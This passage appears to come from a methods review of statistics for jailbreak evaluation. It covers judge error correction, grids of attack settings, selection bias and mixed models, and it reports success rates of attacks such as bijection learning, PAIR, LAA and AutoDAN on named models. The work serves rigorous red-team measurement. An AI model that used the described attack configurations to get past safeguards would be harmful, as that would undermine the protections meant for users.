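If a judge's error rates are the same at every configuration, the expected difference in measured success rate between two configurations is the true difference multiplied by TPR − FPR. This factor is 0.85 for the judge with a 90% true positive rate and a 5% false positive rate. The most successful configuration still has the highest expected measured rate.

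The problem is harder when the judge's error rates depend on the setting. Suppose an attack's true success rate is 10% at both a low and a high temperature, and the judge's TPR is always 90%. If incoherent text at the high temperature raises the FPR from 2% to 12%, the observed success rate rises from 10.8% to 19.8%. The evaluator would wrongly conclude that temperature strongly affects the attack's success rate.

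Missed harm can hide a real increase in the success rate. If longer conversations raise the true rate from 20% to 30% but lower the judge's TPR from 90% to 55%, because the harmful content is spread over more rounds, the observed rate falls from 22% to 20% at a constant FPR of 5%.

Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, gives a general formula for the distortion. The bias at one configuration is

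b = (1 − p) × FPR − p × (1 − TPR),

and the error in the difference between two configurations is the difference between their biases. Small differences in judge accuracy can therefore outweigh a small real effect. In an example from *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026), a true gain of 2 points, to a rate of 65%, looks like a loss of 0.25 points because the judge's TPR is 3 points lower in one condition.

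Crayton tested whether labeling errors vary across prompt conditions in an experiment on false claims, not jailbreaks. Six models answered questions about invented cities, films and scientists under six prompt conditions, and an automatic pipeline labeled the answers. The pipeline's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.916 on 288 responses. Its false positive rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% across conditions, but with so few responses per condition, a statistical test did not rule out equal rates.

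A larger check on 300 matched pairs of responses gave clearer evidence. In the pipeline's measurements, a prompt that expressed confidence in the model's knowledge raised false claims by 9.3 points compared with a neutral prompt. When a separate language model was used as the reference, the rise was 2.3 points, with an interval that included zero. The pipeline therefore overstated the effect by 7.0 points (95% interval 1.3 to 12.8) relative to that reference, which may have errors of its own.

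Beyer and colleagues applied two common judges, the HarmBench classifier and StrongREJECT's fine-tuned model, to about 5.27 million responses from ten attacks on 25 models. The gap between the resulting attack success rates varied widely, reaching 25 percentage points for some attacks and 24 for some models. Whatever single definition of harm is used, the error in at least one judge's success rates must therefore vary with the attack.

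The choice of judge can change which model looks safer. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which a rule-based judge gave an attack a success rate of 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A ChatGPT judge reversed the order, with rates of 64% and 36%.

In another case, an apparent difference between two models largely disappeared when humans labelled the responses. Beyer and colleagues reanalysed a comparison of OpenAI's o1 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 313 harmful requests. An automated judge rated 87.5% of o1's responses and 78.9% of Claude's as safe, a statistically significant difference (p ≈ 0.004). Human labels put the rates at 92% and 90%, and this difference was not significant (p ≈ 0.38). The automated judge had understated Claude's safe-response rate by about 11 percentage points and o1's by about 4.5.

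Schwinn and colleagues found that judge accuracy depended on the attack, the target model and the request. On responses to unmodified requests, for instance, the HarmBench classifier was 45% accurate for Llama-3.1-8B and 58% for Gemma-27B. They conclude that judges perform little better than chance, but their sample makes judges look worse than they would in a normal evaluation, because people labeled only responses that StrongREJECT had already flagged, which leaves out most of the easy refusals. The variation between attacks and models matters more for a response surface than the low average.

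Adding more judges is not a reliable fix. For several requests in the same study, the judges were almost unanimous but often wrong.

### Correcting with human labels

An evaluator can estimate the error rates by having people label a random sample of responses from several attack settings, ideally without seeing the judge's verdicts. The sample has to include responses that the judge labeled safe, because any harmful responses it missed will be among them. It should also resemble the responses in the full experiment. Crayton's pipeline had an F1 score of only 0.669 on a sample weighted towards difficult cases.

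The evaluator then applies the Rogan-Gladen formula at each setting with that setting's own error rates. The corrected rate is uncertain because of both the runs and the labels, and its variance is approximately

[Var(observed rate) + (1 − p)² Var(FPR) + p² Var(TPR)]/(TPR − FPR)²,

where each Var is the sampling variance of an estimate. A judge that barely separates harmful from safe responses has a small denominator, so its corrected rates are very imprecise. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, recommends the bootstrap, which means repeatedly resampling both the test responses and the labeled responses, applying the correction each time, and reporting the spread of the results.

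The number of human labels usually limits the precision of the estimated success rate. Suppose the true rate is 10%, the judge flags 90% of harmful responses and 5% of safe ones, and the evaluator has 5,000 independent runs plus human labels on 100 harmful and 100 safe responses. The 95% margin of error is about 4.7 points, and uncertainty about the judge's false positive rate accounts for over 90% of the variance. Unlimited runs would reduce the margin only to 4.6 points. Reducing it to 2 points would take about 900 labeled safe responses, or 18,000 across 20 settings if each setting needed its own labels.

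Because the false positive rate (FPR) matters so much at low success rates, labels on safe responses are usually more valuable than labels on harmful ones. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes allocating labels adaptively to shorten the confidence interval.

With few labels, the correction can be useless. Crayton corrected one difference using 48 labeled responses per condition and got 3.2 points, with an interval from −14.6 to 19.7. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a study of product recommendations, three of the four corrected rates for one catalog fell below zero because the judge's performance on one class was estimated from three labels.

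Sharing one set of labels across all settings requires less labelling, but it assumes that the judge's error rates don't vary between settings. Fiedler shows this assumption failing in a comparison of two models on biology questions. Both judges graded one model's answers much more accurately than the other's, and a shared correction gave a confidently negative estimate of a difference that was positive. A reasonable compromise is to label responses at a few widely separated settings, such as the lowest and highest temperature, and share the labels only if the error rates look similar. With small samples, similar estimates are weak evidence that the true rates match.

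Fiedler found that another estimator, PPI++, was more stable with weak judges. It starts from the human-labeled success rate and adjusts it:

human rate on the labeled sample + λ × (judge's rate on all responses − judge's rate on the labeled sample).

The evaluator chooses λ to minimise the variance. If the judge is poor, λ is near zero and the estimate is based almost entirely on human labels. This method still needs separate labels for each model or setting.

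Clearer definitions can also reduce errors before any correction. *GuidedBench* gives judges detailed guidelines for each harmful request and reports at least 76% less variance between evaluators. Greater agreement makes results more reproducible, but evaluators can still agree on the wrong judgment if the guidelines describe the wrong harm.

### Other noise, and why it persists

Beyer and colleagues discuss judge error alongside problems that arise earlier in an evaluation. Most of the commonly used test sets have only 100 to 500 harmful requests, and some studies use as few as 40 of them. Small implementation choices also change the measured success rate. On Llama-3.1-8B, the success rate of the optimisation attack GCG ranged from 71% to 85% across reasonable choices of chat formatting, token filtering and numerical precision, and it fell to 47% without a system message. On Llama 2-7B,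 mishandling one whitespace token cut the success rate from 91% to 63%. Having humans judge the responses would not remove this variation, because the responses themselves change.

The authors also give practical reasons for current methods. GCG takes about 256,000 forward passes per request at its default settings, so larger test sets would be expensive and would exclude many academic groups. Small test sets let researchers try ideas quickly and are enough to detect large effects. The authors grant that automated judges, though imperfect, may be the only practical way to score large experiments. They add that image generation advanced quickly despite flawed metrics.

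These reasons justify using cheap evaluations to find promising attacks and defenses more than they justify trusting a small difference between two configurations or a low success rate after hundreds of attempts. Beyer and colleagues suggest checking about 100 responses by hand for each new attack or defense. That would probably expose a judge that mislabels 30% of safe responses, but it could easily miss a false positive rate of 1%, which is enough to produce a false success on most requests after 100 attempts.

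## Testing a grid of attack settings

Repeated runs and human labels make the estimated success rate for one configuration more accurate, but the evaluator has to run several configurations to see how the rate changes with the settings. The standard plan is a full factorial design, or grid, in which the evaluator picks a few values for each setting and runs every combination, usually on the same requests.

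### Main effects and interactions

The main effect of a setting is the change in success rate when that setting changes, averaged over the values of the other settings. Two settings interact if the effect of one depends on the value of the other.

*Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (Maple, Kumar and Tapwal) reports results for a grid of attack settings on Llama-3.1-8B, and the table below shows four of its cells. The attack, bijection learning, uses worked examples to teach the model an encoding of the alphabet and then sends the request in that encoding. The grid varies how many of the 26 letters the encoding leaves unchanged and how many examples the model is given.

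| | 1 example | 2 examples | Effect of the second example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 letters unchanged | 6% | 5% | −1 point |
| 26 letters unchanged | 1% | 17% | +16 points |
| Average | 3.5% | 11% | +7.5 points |

The main effect of the second example is 7.5 points, the average of its effects in the two rows, but it is far from the effect in either row. The interaction is the difference between the two effects, 16 − (−1) = 17 points. Each cell contains one response to each of 100 requests, so if the outcomes were independent, the interaction would have a standard error of about 5 points. An interaction of 17 points is therefore unlikely to be due to chance.

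Interactions are harder to estimate than main effects. In a grid with two values of each setting, an interaction is the difference between one setting's effects at the two values of another setting. This difference has twice the standard error of a main effect, so estimating it equally precisely takes four times as many runs.

A common shortcut is to vary one setting while holding the others at their defaults, keep the best value, and move on to the next setting. In the full 36-cell grid for Llama-3.1-8B, an evaluator who starts with one example would find that 18 unchanged letters works best, at 6%. With 18 unchanged letters, eight examples works best, at 8%. Changing the letters again doesn't help, because 26 unchanged letters with eight examples gives 7%. The search stops at 8% and misses the two configurations that reached 17%, which had 26 unchanged letters with two or four examples.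 An evaluator who started with two examples would have found one of them immediately.

A grid also gives more precise estimates from the same number of runs. With 400 runs spread evenly over a two-by-two grid, each main effect is estimated by comparing 200 runs with the other 200. Changing one setting at a time splits the 400 runs among three configurations, so each effect is estimated by comparing about 133 runs with another 133, and the interaction can't be estimated.

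The drawback of a full grid is its size, since five settings with six values each make 7,776 configurations. A fractional factorial design runs only a chosen subset, but some effects then cannot be separated. For example, three settings with two values each have eight combinations, and the usual half-size design runs four of them. Each main effect is then mixed with the interaction between the other two settings. This is a reasonable tradeoff when interactions are small, but the table above shows that they are not always small for jailbreaks.

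### Best, mean and union

Maple and colleagues tested two families of attack on 100 requests from HarmBench, chosen in proportion to its seven categories of harm. For PAIR, in which a second model revises the prompt, they combined three templates with one, two or three rounds of revision. They ran the nine resulting configurations on Mistral-7B and Qwen3-0.6B. PAIR normally allows several parallel streams of revisions, but they used only one so that extra attempts would not obscure the effect of the template. For bijection learning, they combined six settings for the number of unchanged letters with six for the number of examples. They ran those 36 configurations on the same two models and on Llama-3.1-8B, with one response per request and configuration. They used the HarmBench classifier to judge the responses to both attacks.

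They propose two measures to report alongside the best success rate. The Variant Sensitivity Measure (VSM) is

(best rate − mean rate)/best rate,

where both rates are taken over all the configurations tested. It is 0 when every configuration does equally well and approaches 1 when only a few work. Union Coverage is the share of requests on which at least one configuration succeeded.

| Attack and model | Best | Mean | VSM | Union Coverage |
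|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, Mistral-7B | 69% | 39.7% | 0.425 | 88% |
| PAIR, Qwen3-0.6B | 75% | 51.6% | 0.312 | 93% |
| Bijection, Mistral-7B | 81% | 15.9% | 0.803 | 100% |
| Bijection, Qwen3-0.6B | 52% | 7.1% | 0.864 | 85% |
| Bijection, Llama-3.1-8B | 17% | 2.7% | 0.842 | 43% |

The paper concludes that the best rate overstates typical performance, by a factor of five for bijection learning on Mistral-7B, and understates how many requests are vulnerable, by 18 to 33 percentage points.

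They think the strongest objection is that the best success rate is the right one to report, because it represents what an attacker can actually do. They agree that it correctly summarises the strongest single configuration, and they don't propose dropping it. But they reply that it can't distinguish an attack that works at most settings from one that works only after a long search, and that it leaves out requests on which only other configurations succeed.

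The first part of this reply matters only if the attacker doesn't know which configuration is best. An attacker who can look up the best settings in a published paper has no reason to care about the mean. The second part still applies to that attacker, who can try several configurations on the same request.

Two other objections are that grids are expensive and that readers can already infer the variation from published ablations. The paper answers that it only asks researchers to report the configurations they have already run, and that nobody can calculate a union from separate success rates without knowing which requests succeeded. The second answer is clearly right, because two configurations with success rates of 40% each could have a union anywhere from 40% to 80%.

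VSM depends heavily on which configurations the evaluator includes. On Llama-3.1-8B, 24 of the 36 bijection configurations never succeeded, and dropping them would lower VSM from 0.84 to 0.52. For PAIR on Mistral-7B, keeping only the three configurations with three rounds would lower it from 0.425 to 0.145. An attacker who can run three rounds would have little reason to stop after one, so it isn't obvious that the shorter versions belong in the average. A high VSM may mean that an attack is fragile, or only that the researchers tested many unpromising settings.

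The bijection grid also raises doubts about what the attack contributes. The best results on all three models came with all 26 letters unchanged, so the encoding did nothing. On Mistral-7B, the six configurations with unchanged letters produced 394 of the 574 successes. The paper doesn't report a success rate for the plain requests, so we can't tell from the grid how much the worked examples added.

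### Do different configurations reach different requests?

Maple and colleagues describe the PAIR templates as complementary, meaning that different templates succeed on different requests. Their evidence is that the union of the three templates is well above the best one. But some gain is expected whenever an attack gets more attempts. If each template's successes fell on requests at random, independently of the others, the union would be

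1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)(1 − c),

where a, b and c are the three success rates. The next table compares this with the unions that Maple and colleagues observed.

| Model and rounds | Rates of the three templates | Union if independent | Observed union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, 1 round | 19%, 17%, 24% | 49% | 48% |
| Mistral-7B, 2 rounds | 42%, 31%, 47% | 79% | 75% |
| Mistral-7B, 3 rounds | 53%, 55%, 69% | 93% | 88% |
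| Qwen3-0.6B, 1 round | 28%, 31%, 35% | 68% | 66% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, 2 rounds | 53%, 56%, 61% | 92% | 88% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, 3 rounds | 61%, 64%, 75% | 96% | 93% |

If the templates specialised in different requests, the observed unions would be higher than the unions expected under independence. All six are slightly lower, so the templates' successes overlap a little more than they would by chance. This is no evidence of specialisation and only weak evidence of extra overlap, because the differences are small and the six comparisons share the same 100 requests.

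Successes overlap much more across settings in the bijection grid. On Llama-3.1-8B, at least one of the 36 settings succeeded on 43% of requests, compared with about 64% expected if the settings had succeeded independently at their observed rates.

Overlap doesn't rule out some benefit from variety, because repeated runs of one configuration also overlap, as easier requests tend to succeed again. The missing control is to run the best configuration as many times as there are configurations in the union. For PAIR on Mistral-7B with three rounds, that means running the best template three times. If its 69% success rate came from requests that always succeed, three runs would still give 69%. If every request had a 69% chance on each run, they would give 97%. The observed union of 88% is between these figures. If success rates across requests followed a beta distribution, with a correlation of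 one third between runs of the same request, three runs of the best template would reach 89%, and using the other two templates would have added nothing over repeating the best one.

For bijection learning on Llama-3.1-8B, the control would be 36 runs of a configuration that succeeded 17% of the time. Their union could be anywhere from 17% to over 99%, so it might easily exceed the grid's union of 43%. Two thirds of the grid's runs went to configurations that never worked. The benefit of repetition would depend partly on the target's temperature, since replicates at temperature 0 mostly give the same result.

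Nguyen and colleagues recommend a related control in which the evaluator sends the unmodified requests with the same generation settings and number of responses as the attack. This shows how much of the gain comes from extra attempts and how much from changing the prompt. An evaluator needs both controls to tell whether variety helps.

Even without these controls, Union Coverage is a valid estimate of what an attacker would achieve by trying each configuration once. However, judge errors accumulate over many attempts. With 36 attempts and a false-positive rate of 1%, independent errors would produce a false success on about 30% of requests. On Mistral-7B, 15 configurations had no successes in 1,500 responses, so the judge rarely flagged those outputs. Its false-positive rate could still be higher where the model gave readable answers, so the 100% Union Coverage could include some false successes.

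A more direct test of complementarity is to run each request twice under every configuration. The evaluator can then compare how often two runs of the same template disagree with how often runs of different templates do. If two templates are equally successful and their runs disagree no more often than repeat runs of either one, they are interchangeable.

*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) used a much larger replicated design, with 100 random variations of the input for each request and 300 sampled responses to each variation. For a variation that succeeds 2% of the time, the estimated success rate has a standard error of 0.8 percentage points, which is small enough to tell real differences between variations from chance. With 400 requests, this design takes 12 million responses per model, which is practical only with small open models and an automated judge.

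### The best cell is partly luck

The measured success rate of the best cell in a grid is usually an overestimate, because that cell ranks first partly by luck. The size of the bias depends on how many cells have rates close to the highest.

On Mistral-7B, the top-scoring bijection configuration succeeded on 81 of 100 requests, with a Wilson interval of 72% to 87%. The runner-up succeeded on 80, so the grid can't show which of the two is better. The interval is also somewhat optimistic, because it assumes that the evaluator chose the configuration before seeing the results. The error is small because only two configurations were close to the top. If both had a true rate of 80%, the higher of their two observed rates would average about 82%.

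The bias matters more when several cells have similar, low rates. On Llama-3.1-8B, the five configurations with 26 unchanged letters and at least two examples had rates of 17%, 17%, 13%, 7% and 7%, which average 12.2%. If all five had a true rate of 12.2% and the runs were independent, the highest observed rate would still average about 16%. A chi-squared test for equal rates gives p ≈ 0.05, so the true rates may differ, but much of the gap between 12% and 17% could be luck.

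VSM has the same bias because it depends on the maximum. Suppose all 36 configurations had a true success rate of 10%, so that the true VSM was 0. With 100 independent runs per configuration, the highest measured success rate would average about 17%, and the measured VSM would be about 0.4.

The usual remedy is to choose the best configuration with one set of runs and estimate its rate with new ones. If the result is meant to apply to harmful requests in general, the new runs should also use new requests. Emulators are another partial remedy because they use neighbouring cells to smooth out noise.

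### When the model's instructions are part of the grid

The attacker doesn't control every setting that affects success. A company that deploys a model usually gives it a system prompt, a set of standing instructions placed before the conversation. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* describes a grid that varied these instructions while keeping the attack fixed. The grid covered seven open models, three attacks and six states. The states were the default and five system prompts, each describing a personality trait such as conscientiousness or agreeableness.

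They prepared the attack for each of 50 requests in the default state and then sent the same text in all six states. The main runs used temperature 0, and GPT-4 judged the responses. The system prompts were unrelated to safety, and without an attack, none of the harmful requests succeeded in any state.

The table shows four of the 21 combinations of model and attack, followed by the average of all 21. The LAA attack uses the probabilities the model assigns to its next words, and AutoDAN evolves a prompt by genetic search.

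| | Default | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, LAA | 2% | 14% | 58% | 16% | 10% | 44% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, LAA | 90% | 82% | 86% | 38% | 52% | 72% |
| Llama-2-7B, AutoDAN | 16% | 16% | 16% | 18% | 18% | 18% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AutoDAN | 54% | 58% | 42% | 36% | 2% | 48% |
| Average of all 21 | 38% | 41% | 39% | 37% | 33% | 41% |

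The effect of a system prompt depends on the model and the attack. Average success rates differ by only 8 points between prompts, but the rate for a single combination of model and attack can change by more than 50. An evaluator who looked only at the system prompt's main effect would therefore wrongly conclude that it hardly matters. For example, the conscientiousness prompt raised LAA's success on Llama-2-7B by 56 points but left AutoDAN's unchanged.

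The paper emphasises that in 18 of the 21 combinations, at least one of the five other states had a higher success rate than the default. This count is weaker evidence than it sounds, because it compares the default's rate with the highest of five others. If the default were no different from the other states, at least one of them would still beat it in about five-sixths of the combinations, or 17 or 18 of the 21, ignoring ties. The size of the largest changes is much better evidence. For example, the Wilson intervals for 1 success in 50 (0.4% to 10.5%) and 29 in 50 (44% to 71%) don't overlap.

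The paper also tests whether the results depend on exact wording, using LAA on Llama-2-13B with ten paraphrases of each of the five prompts. The traits kept the same order, and differences between traits explained 73.5% of the variance in success rates. However, each original prompt's success rate was 6 to 17 points below the average of its paraphrases. In this case, one wording per trait was enough to rank the traits but not to estimate their success rates well.

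The largest effect also depended on the requests. It held on the full AdvBench set of 520 requests, from which the 50 were drawn, where the conscientiousness prompt raised LAA's success rate on Llama-2-7B from 1.5% to 54%. But on two other test sets, scored with a keyword judge, the success rate was 0% in all six states, so the effect may not occur with other harmful requests.

Temperature adds a further interaction, which was tested only on Llama-2-7B. Under LAA, the success rates in the six states were furthest apart at temperature 0 and moved closer together as the temperature rose. In the default state, the rate increased from 2% at temperature 0 to 20% at temperature 1. Under AutoDAN, the rates were similar at temperature 0 and spread out at higher temperatures. Under PAIR, the rates showed no clear trend and were all below 20%.

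The choice of temperature affects how much system prompts appear to matter in the grid. At temperature 0, they seem to matter a great deal under LAA and very little under AutoDAN. LAA's low default rate of 2% is partly because the attack was run at a temperature it wasn't designed for; the original LAA paper used temperature 1. Two suggested explanations, neither of them tested, are that randomness masks the effect of the system prompt under LAA and that it weakens AutoDAN's control over the response.

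The paper proposes summarising sensitivity to the system prompt as 1 minus twice the standard deviation of the success rates across states. Under LAA, Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B have similar default success rates, at 88% and 90%, but scores of 0.88 and 0.62. A single lucky cell affects this score less than it affects VSM. Like VSM, the score depends on which states the evaluator includes, and the paper acknowledges that five personality traits don't represent the instructions that models receive in practice. The paper also tests 15 role prompts shared by real users. With these, LAA's success rate on Llama-2-7B ranged from 10% to 86%, compared with a default rate of 2%.

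### Sampling a space too large for a grid

When attacks combine many components, even a fractional grid can be impractical. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, had more than 100 million possible configurations to choose from. They tested 1,000 sampled at random and 500 that an experienced tester chose by hand. Both sets were spread about evenly over 23 basic types of attack, so the comparison is mostly about how the tester combined the other components.

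The expert's configurations had higher average success rates. On the two models where attacks often worked, the expert's set also contained about 6 and 13 times as many configurations that succeeded on at least 75% of the requests in at least one domain of misuse, though it was half the size.

However, the random and expert configurations exposed largely the same weak areas. Their average success rates had a rank correlation of 0.93 across the ten combinations of two models and five domains. Timm and colleagues conclude that the expert strengthened attacks on weaknesses that random sampling already exposed and did not find new kinds of weakness.

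That conclusion goes somewhat beyond the evidence. With only ten pairs, the 95% interval for the correlation would run from about 0.72 to 0.98 even if the pairs were independent. Part of the correlation could also come from one model being weaker than the other in most domains. Two sets of attacks can produce the same ranking of average success rates while succeeding on different requests, just as two PAIR templates could. The result still supports using random configurations to compare average vulnerability across domains, at least for models that are fairly easy to attack.

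Random sampling is much less suited to finding the maximum. A sample of 1,000 configurations is almost certain to include one of the best 1%, but has only about a 10% chance of including one of the best 0.01%. In a space of 100 million, the top 0.01% contains 10,000 configurations, and a skilled attacker who knows which components work well together could find one far sooner than a random search would.

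## Regression and hierarchical models of attack success

A grid estimates the success rate of each configuration separately. With thousands of configurations and only a few runs of each, most of these estimates are too noisy to use. A regression assumes that p(q, x) follows a simple formula, so every run helps to estimate every effect. If the formula fits poorly, the estimates will be inaccurate.

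### The model, term by term

For binary outcomes the usual formula is

logit p = α + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + β₁₂x₁x₂ + u + v.

The left side is the log-odds of success, ln(p/(1 − p)). It is 0 when p is 50%, −1.39 when p is 20% and −4.6 when p is 1%. Log-odds can take any value, so the formula never predicts a probability below 0 or above 1.

The intercept α is the log-odds of success at the baseline settings. Each β is the change in log-odds when its setting x rises by one unit, with the other settings at baseline. A setting without a natural order, such as the template, gets a 0/1 variable for every value except one, the reference. The product term β₁₂x₁x₂ is an interaction.

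Raising e to the power β gives an odds ratio. If β is 0.69, the setting doubles the odds, which raises the probability of success from 1% to 2%, from 20% to 33%, or from 50% to 67%. The same effect in log-odds therefore changes the probability by a different number of percentage points depending on where it starts, and two settings that interact on one scale may not interact on the other.

The last two terms, u for the request and v for the model, describe how much easier this request or this target is than average. An evaluator can treat u as a random effect, which means assuming that its values come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance σ², and estimating σ² from the data. If each request had a separate free parameter instead, a request with no successes would get a log-odds of minus infinity. Three or four target models provide too little information to estimate a variance,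 so v is usually a fixed effect, with one coefficient per model. A regression with both kinds of term is called a mixed, multilevel or hierarchical model.

### Partial pooling and priors

Random effects can apply to configurations as well as requests, and they pull estimates based on few runs toward the overall mean. Suppose success rates across many configurations have a mean of 20% and a standard deviation of 12 points, which a Beta(2, 8) distribution describes. One configuration has 3 successes in 5 runs. The Beta distribution works like ten extra runs with two successes, so the estimate is (3 + 2)/(5 + 10) = 33%, rather than the observed 60%. The 95% interval is 13% to 58%, compared with a Wilson interval of 23% to 88%. With 60 successes in 100 runs, the estimate would be 56%, because the ten extra runs would have less weight.

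This is called partial pooling, and it reduces the bias from picking the best cell in a grid. Among the five bijection configurations on Llama-3.1-8B with rates from 7% to 17%, it would lower the 17% estimate to about 15% and raise the 7% estimate to about 9%. But it also pulls the estimate for a truly exceptional configuration toward the others, so an evaluator looking for the worst case still has to rerun any cell with few attempts and a high rate.

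A Bayesian version of the model also needs a prior, which is a probability distribution the evaluator assigns to each unknown parameter before seeing the data. Combining the prior with the data gives a posterior distribution, and the evaluator reports a credible interval that contains, for example, 95% of the posterior probability. The evaluator can also update the posterior after each batch of runs, and some adaptive designs use these updates.

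*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) is a framework and software package built on these models at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. It handles data with several levels, such as repeated runs within questions, questions within subject areas, and subject areas within AI models. Luettgau and colleagues recommend it especially for evaluations with fewer than about 20 data points. Their examples are tests of ability, but jailbreak data have the same structure.

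In one example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly answered 47% of 1,257 coding questions and 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions. The average over all questions is about 78% because most of them are reasoning questions. HiBayES puts overall performance midway between the two areas. Luettgau and colleagues say that the simple average overestimates performance, but the two figures measure different things, since the simple average weights questions equally and the HiBayES estimate weights areas equally. An evaluator with 300 fraud requests and 30 weapons requests faces the same choice of weighting, and has to base it on harm rather than statistics.

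The example also shows why the choice of prior matters. Luettgau and colleagues describe their priors as mildly informative, but the prior for the standard deviation between areas puts 95% of its probability below 0.2 in log-odds, while coding and reasoning differ by about 1.8. Thousands of questions were enough to overcome the prior here, but small samples might not be. If the standard deviation were 0.1, the data from a group with 10 runs and a 20% success rate would get less than 2% of the weight in that group's estimate. Reusing this prior in a small jailbreak evaluation would erase most of the differences between groups.

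Their rule for equivalence is also risky. They conclude that two models perform equally well if one credible interval lies entirely inside the other. A model with five runs has an interval so wide that it could contain almost any other model's. It would be safer to calculate the posterior distribution of the difference between the two models, and then the probability that this difference is smaller than some margin that matters.

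The framework's third example deals with overdispersion. On GAIA, a set of 165 tasks for AI agents, models tended to succeed on all attempts at a task or on none. Luettgau and colleagues therefore used a beta-binomial model, which gives each task its own success probability. The UK AI Security Institute's summary, also titled *HiBayES*, reports that it fitted better than a binomial model. Larsen found that plain harmful requests also tend to get the same outcome every time, so a beta-binomial model would often suit them too.

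### How much requests differ

Van Doren and Ford (2025), in *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models*, fitted a mixed model to human ratings of attacks with text and images. A team of 26 testers wrote 363 pairs of attack prompts, each with a text-only version and a version with an image. The researchers sent every prompt to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.5, Pixtral 12B and Qwen VL Plus. Seventeen annotators rated the 2,904 responses for harm, producing 47,408 ratings.

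The binomial model had fixed effects for target model, format, attack strategy, type of harm and how the image and text were combined, plus an interaction between target model and format. It also had random intercepts for prompts (variance 3.67) and annotators (variance 0.43).

The prompt variance corresponds to a standard deviation of 1.92 in log-odds. If a typical prompt succeeds 20% of the time, a prompt one standard deviation harder succeeds about 3.5% of the time, and one a standard deviation easier about 63%. The same calculation for annotators gives a range of only 11% to 33%. Here a prompt means a request plus its wording and strategy, so the variance includes differences in how well the testers wrote the attacks.

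With variation this large, a typical prompt's success probability can be far from the average over prompts. The next table compares the two. The first column of figures gives Van Doren and Ford's estimates with both random effects set to zero, and the second averages over the random effects.

| Model and format | Typical prompt | Average over prompts and annotators | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
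| GPT-4o, image | 2% | 8% | 8% |
| GPT-4o, text | 19% | 29% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, image | 2% | 6% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, text | 5% | 13% | 14% |
| Pixtral 12B, image | 70% | 62% | 61% |
| Pixtral 12B, text | 73% | 65% | 64% |
| Qwen VL Plus, image | 43% | 45% | 45% |
| Qwen VL Plus, text | 21% | 31% | 32% |

The averages closely match the observed rates, which suggests that the normal distribution describes the prompts reasonably well. On text prompts, Pixtral looks about 15 times as vulnerable as Claude for a typical prompt, but less than 5 times as vulnerable on average across prompts. A few easy prompts account for much of Claude's average. Papers that report predicted probabilities from a mixed model should state whether these are for a typical prompt or averaged across prompts.

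Interactions are also often misread. Van Doren and Ford report that text-only prompts were more successful overall, with a coefficient of 2.39. Because their regression includes an interaction between prompt type and model, that coefficient applies only to the reference model, GPT-4o, where text multiplies the odds of success by about 11. For Qwen the effect is 2.39 − 3.39 = −1.00, so images work better. Averaged over the four models, the effect of text is about 0.69, which doubles the odds.

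The standard errors are probably too small for comparisons between models. Up to 17 people rated each response and mostly agreed, but the regression has no random effect for the individual response to account for this clustering. In the regression, Claude is significantly less vulnerable than GPT-4o to image prompts (p < 0.001), but the observed rates were 7.0% and 8.4% on 363 responses each. This 1.4-point difference has a standard error of up to 2 points if the two sets are treated as separate samples. The gap between Pixtral and Claude is much larger and is not in doubt.

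Attack strategy varies only between prompts, so its coefficients have standard errors about six times as large as those of the model coefficients. Van Doren and Ford list role play, refusal suppression and strategic framing as effective strategies, but only role play differed significantly from the reference strategy of adding noise to the prompt.

### Interactions between model, language and format

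In *Same Model, Different Weakness*, Ford, Van Doren and colleagues (2026) put the same 363 scenarios to four newer models in US English and Mexican Spanish. Each scenario again had a text-only and an image version. Nine native speakers of each language rated the responses, giving 52,272 ratings in total. Any rating above "not at all harmful" counted as a successful attack.

This study used a Bayesian mixed model with an interaction between model, language and format. The fixed effects had normal priors with a standard deviation of 2, which puts about 95% of the probability on odds ratios between 1/50 and 50. The standard deviation between prompts was 1.74, similar to the first study and larger than the spread between the four models (a little over 1). Any overall success rate therefore depends heavily on which prompts are chosen.

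| Model | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.3% | 11.4% |
| GPT-5 | 18.1% | 11.2% |
| Pixtral Large | 50.5% | 32.0% |
| Qwen Omni | 31.2% | 35.6% |

The most vulnerable model was Pixtral in English and Qwen in Spanish. A regression without an interaction between model and language could not reproduce this change, because it would give Spanish the same effect on every model.

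Because of the three-way interaction, the size of this reversal also depends on the prompt format. For text prompts, Pixtral's log-odds of success were 1.69 above Qwen's in English and 0.22 below them in Spanish, a swing of 1.91. For image prompts, they were 0.93 above Qwen's in English and 0.29 below them in Spanish, a swing of 1.22. The difference between the two swings, 0.69, is the three-way interaction for this pair of models.

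Each language had its own raters, so a difference between languages could come from the raters rather than the models. Ford and colleagues reply that a more lenient panel would lower every model's rate, but Qwen's went up. That rules out uniform leniency, but the panels could still differ on particular kinds of response, such as mildly harmful ones, which count as successes here. Having bilingual raters score both sets of responses would test this.

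The reversal comes from comparing models within each panel, so this problem affects it less. However, the 3.6-point gap in Spanish is based on 726 responses per model. Treating the models' responses as separate samples gives the gap a standard error of up to 2.5 points, so the evidence that Qwen is worse than Pixtral in Spanish is weaker than the paper's narrow intervals suggest. The evidence that Pixtral's 19-point disadvantage in English disappeared in Spanish is much stronger.

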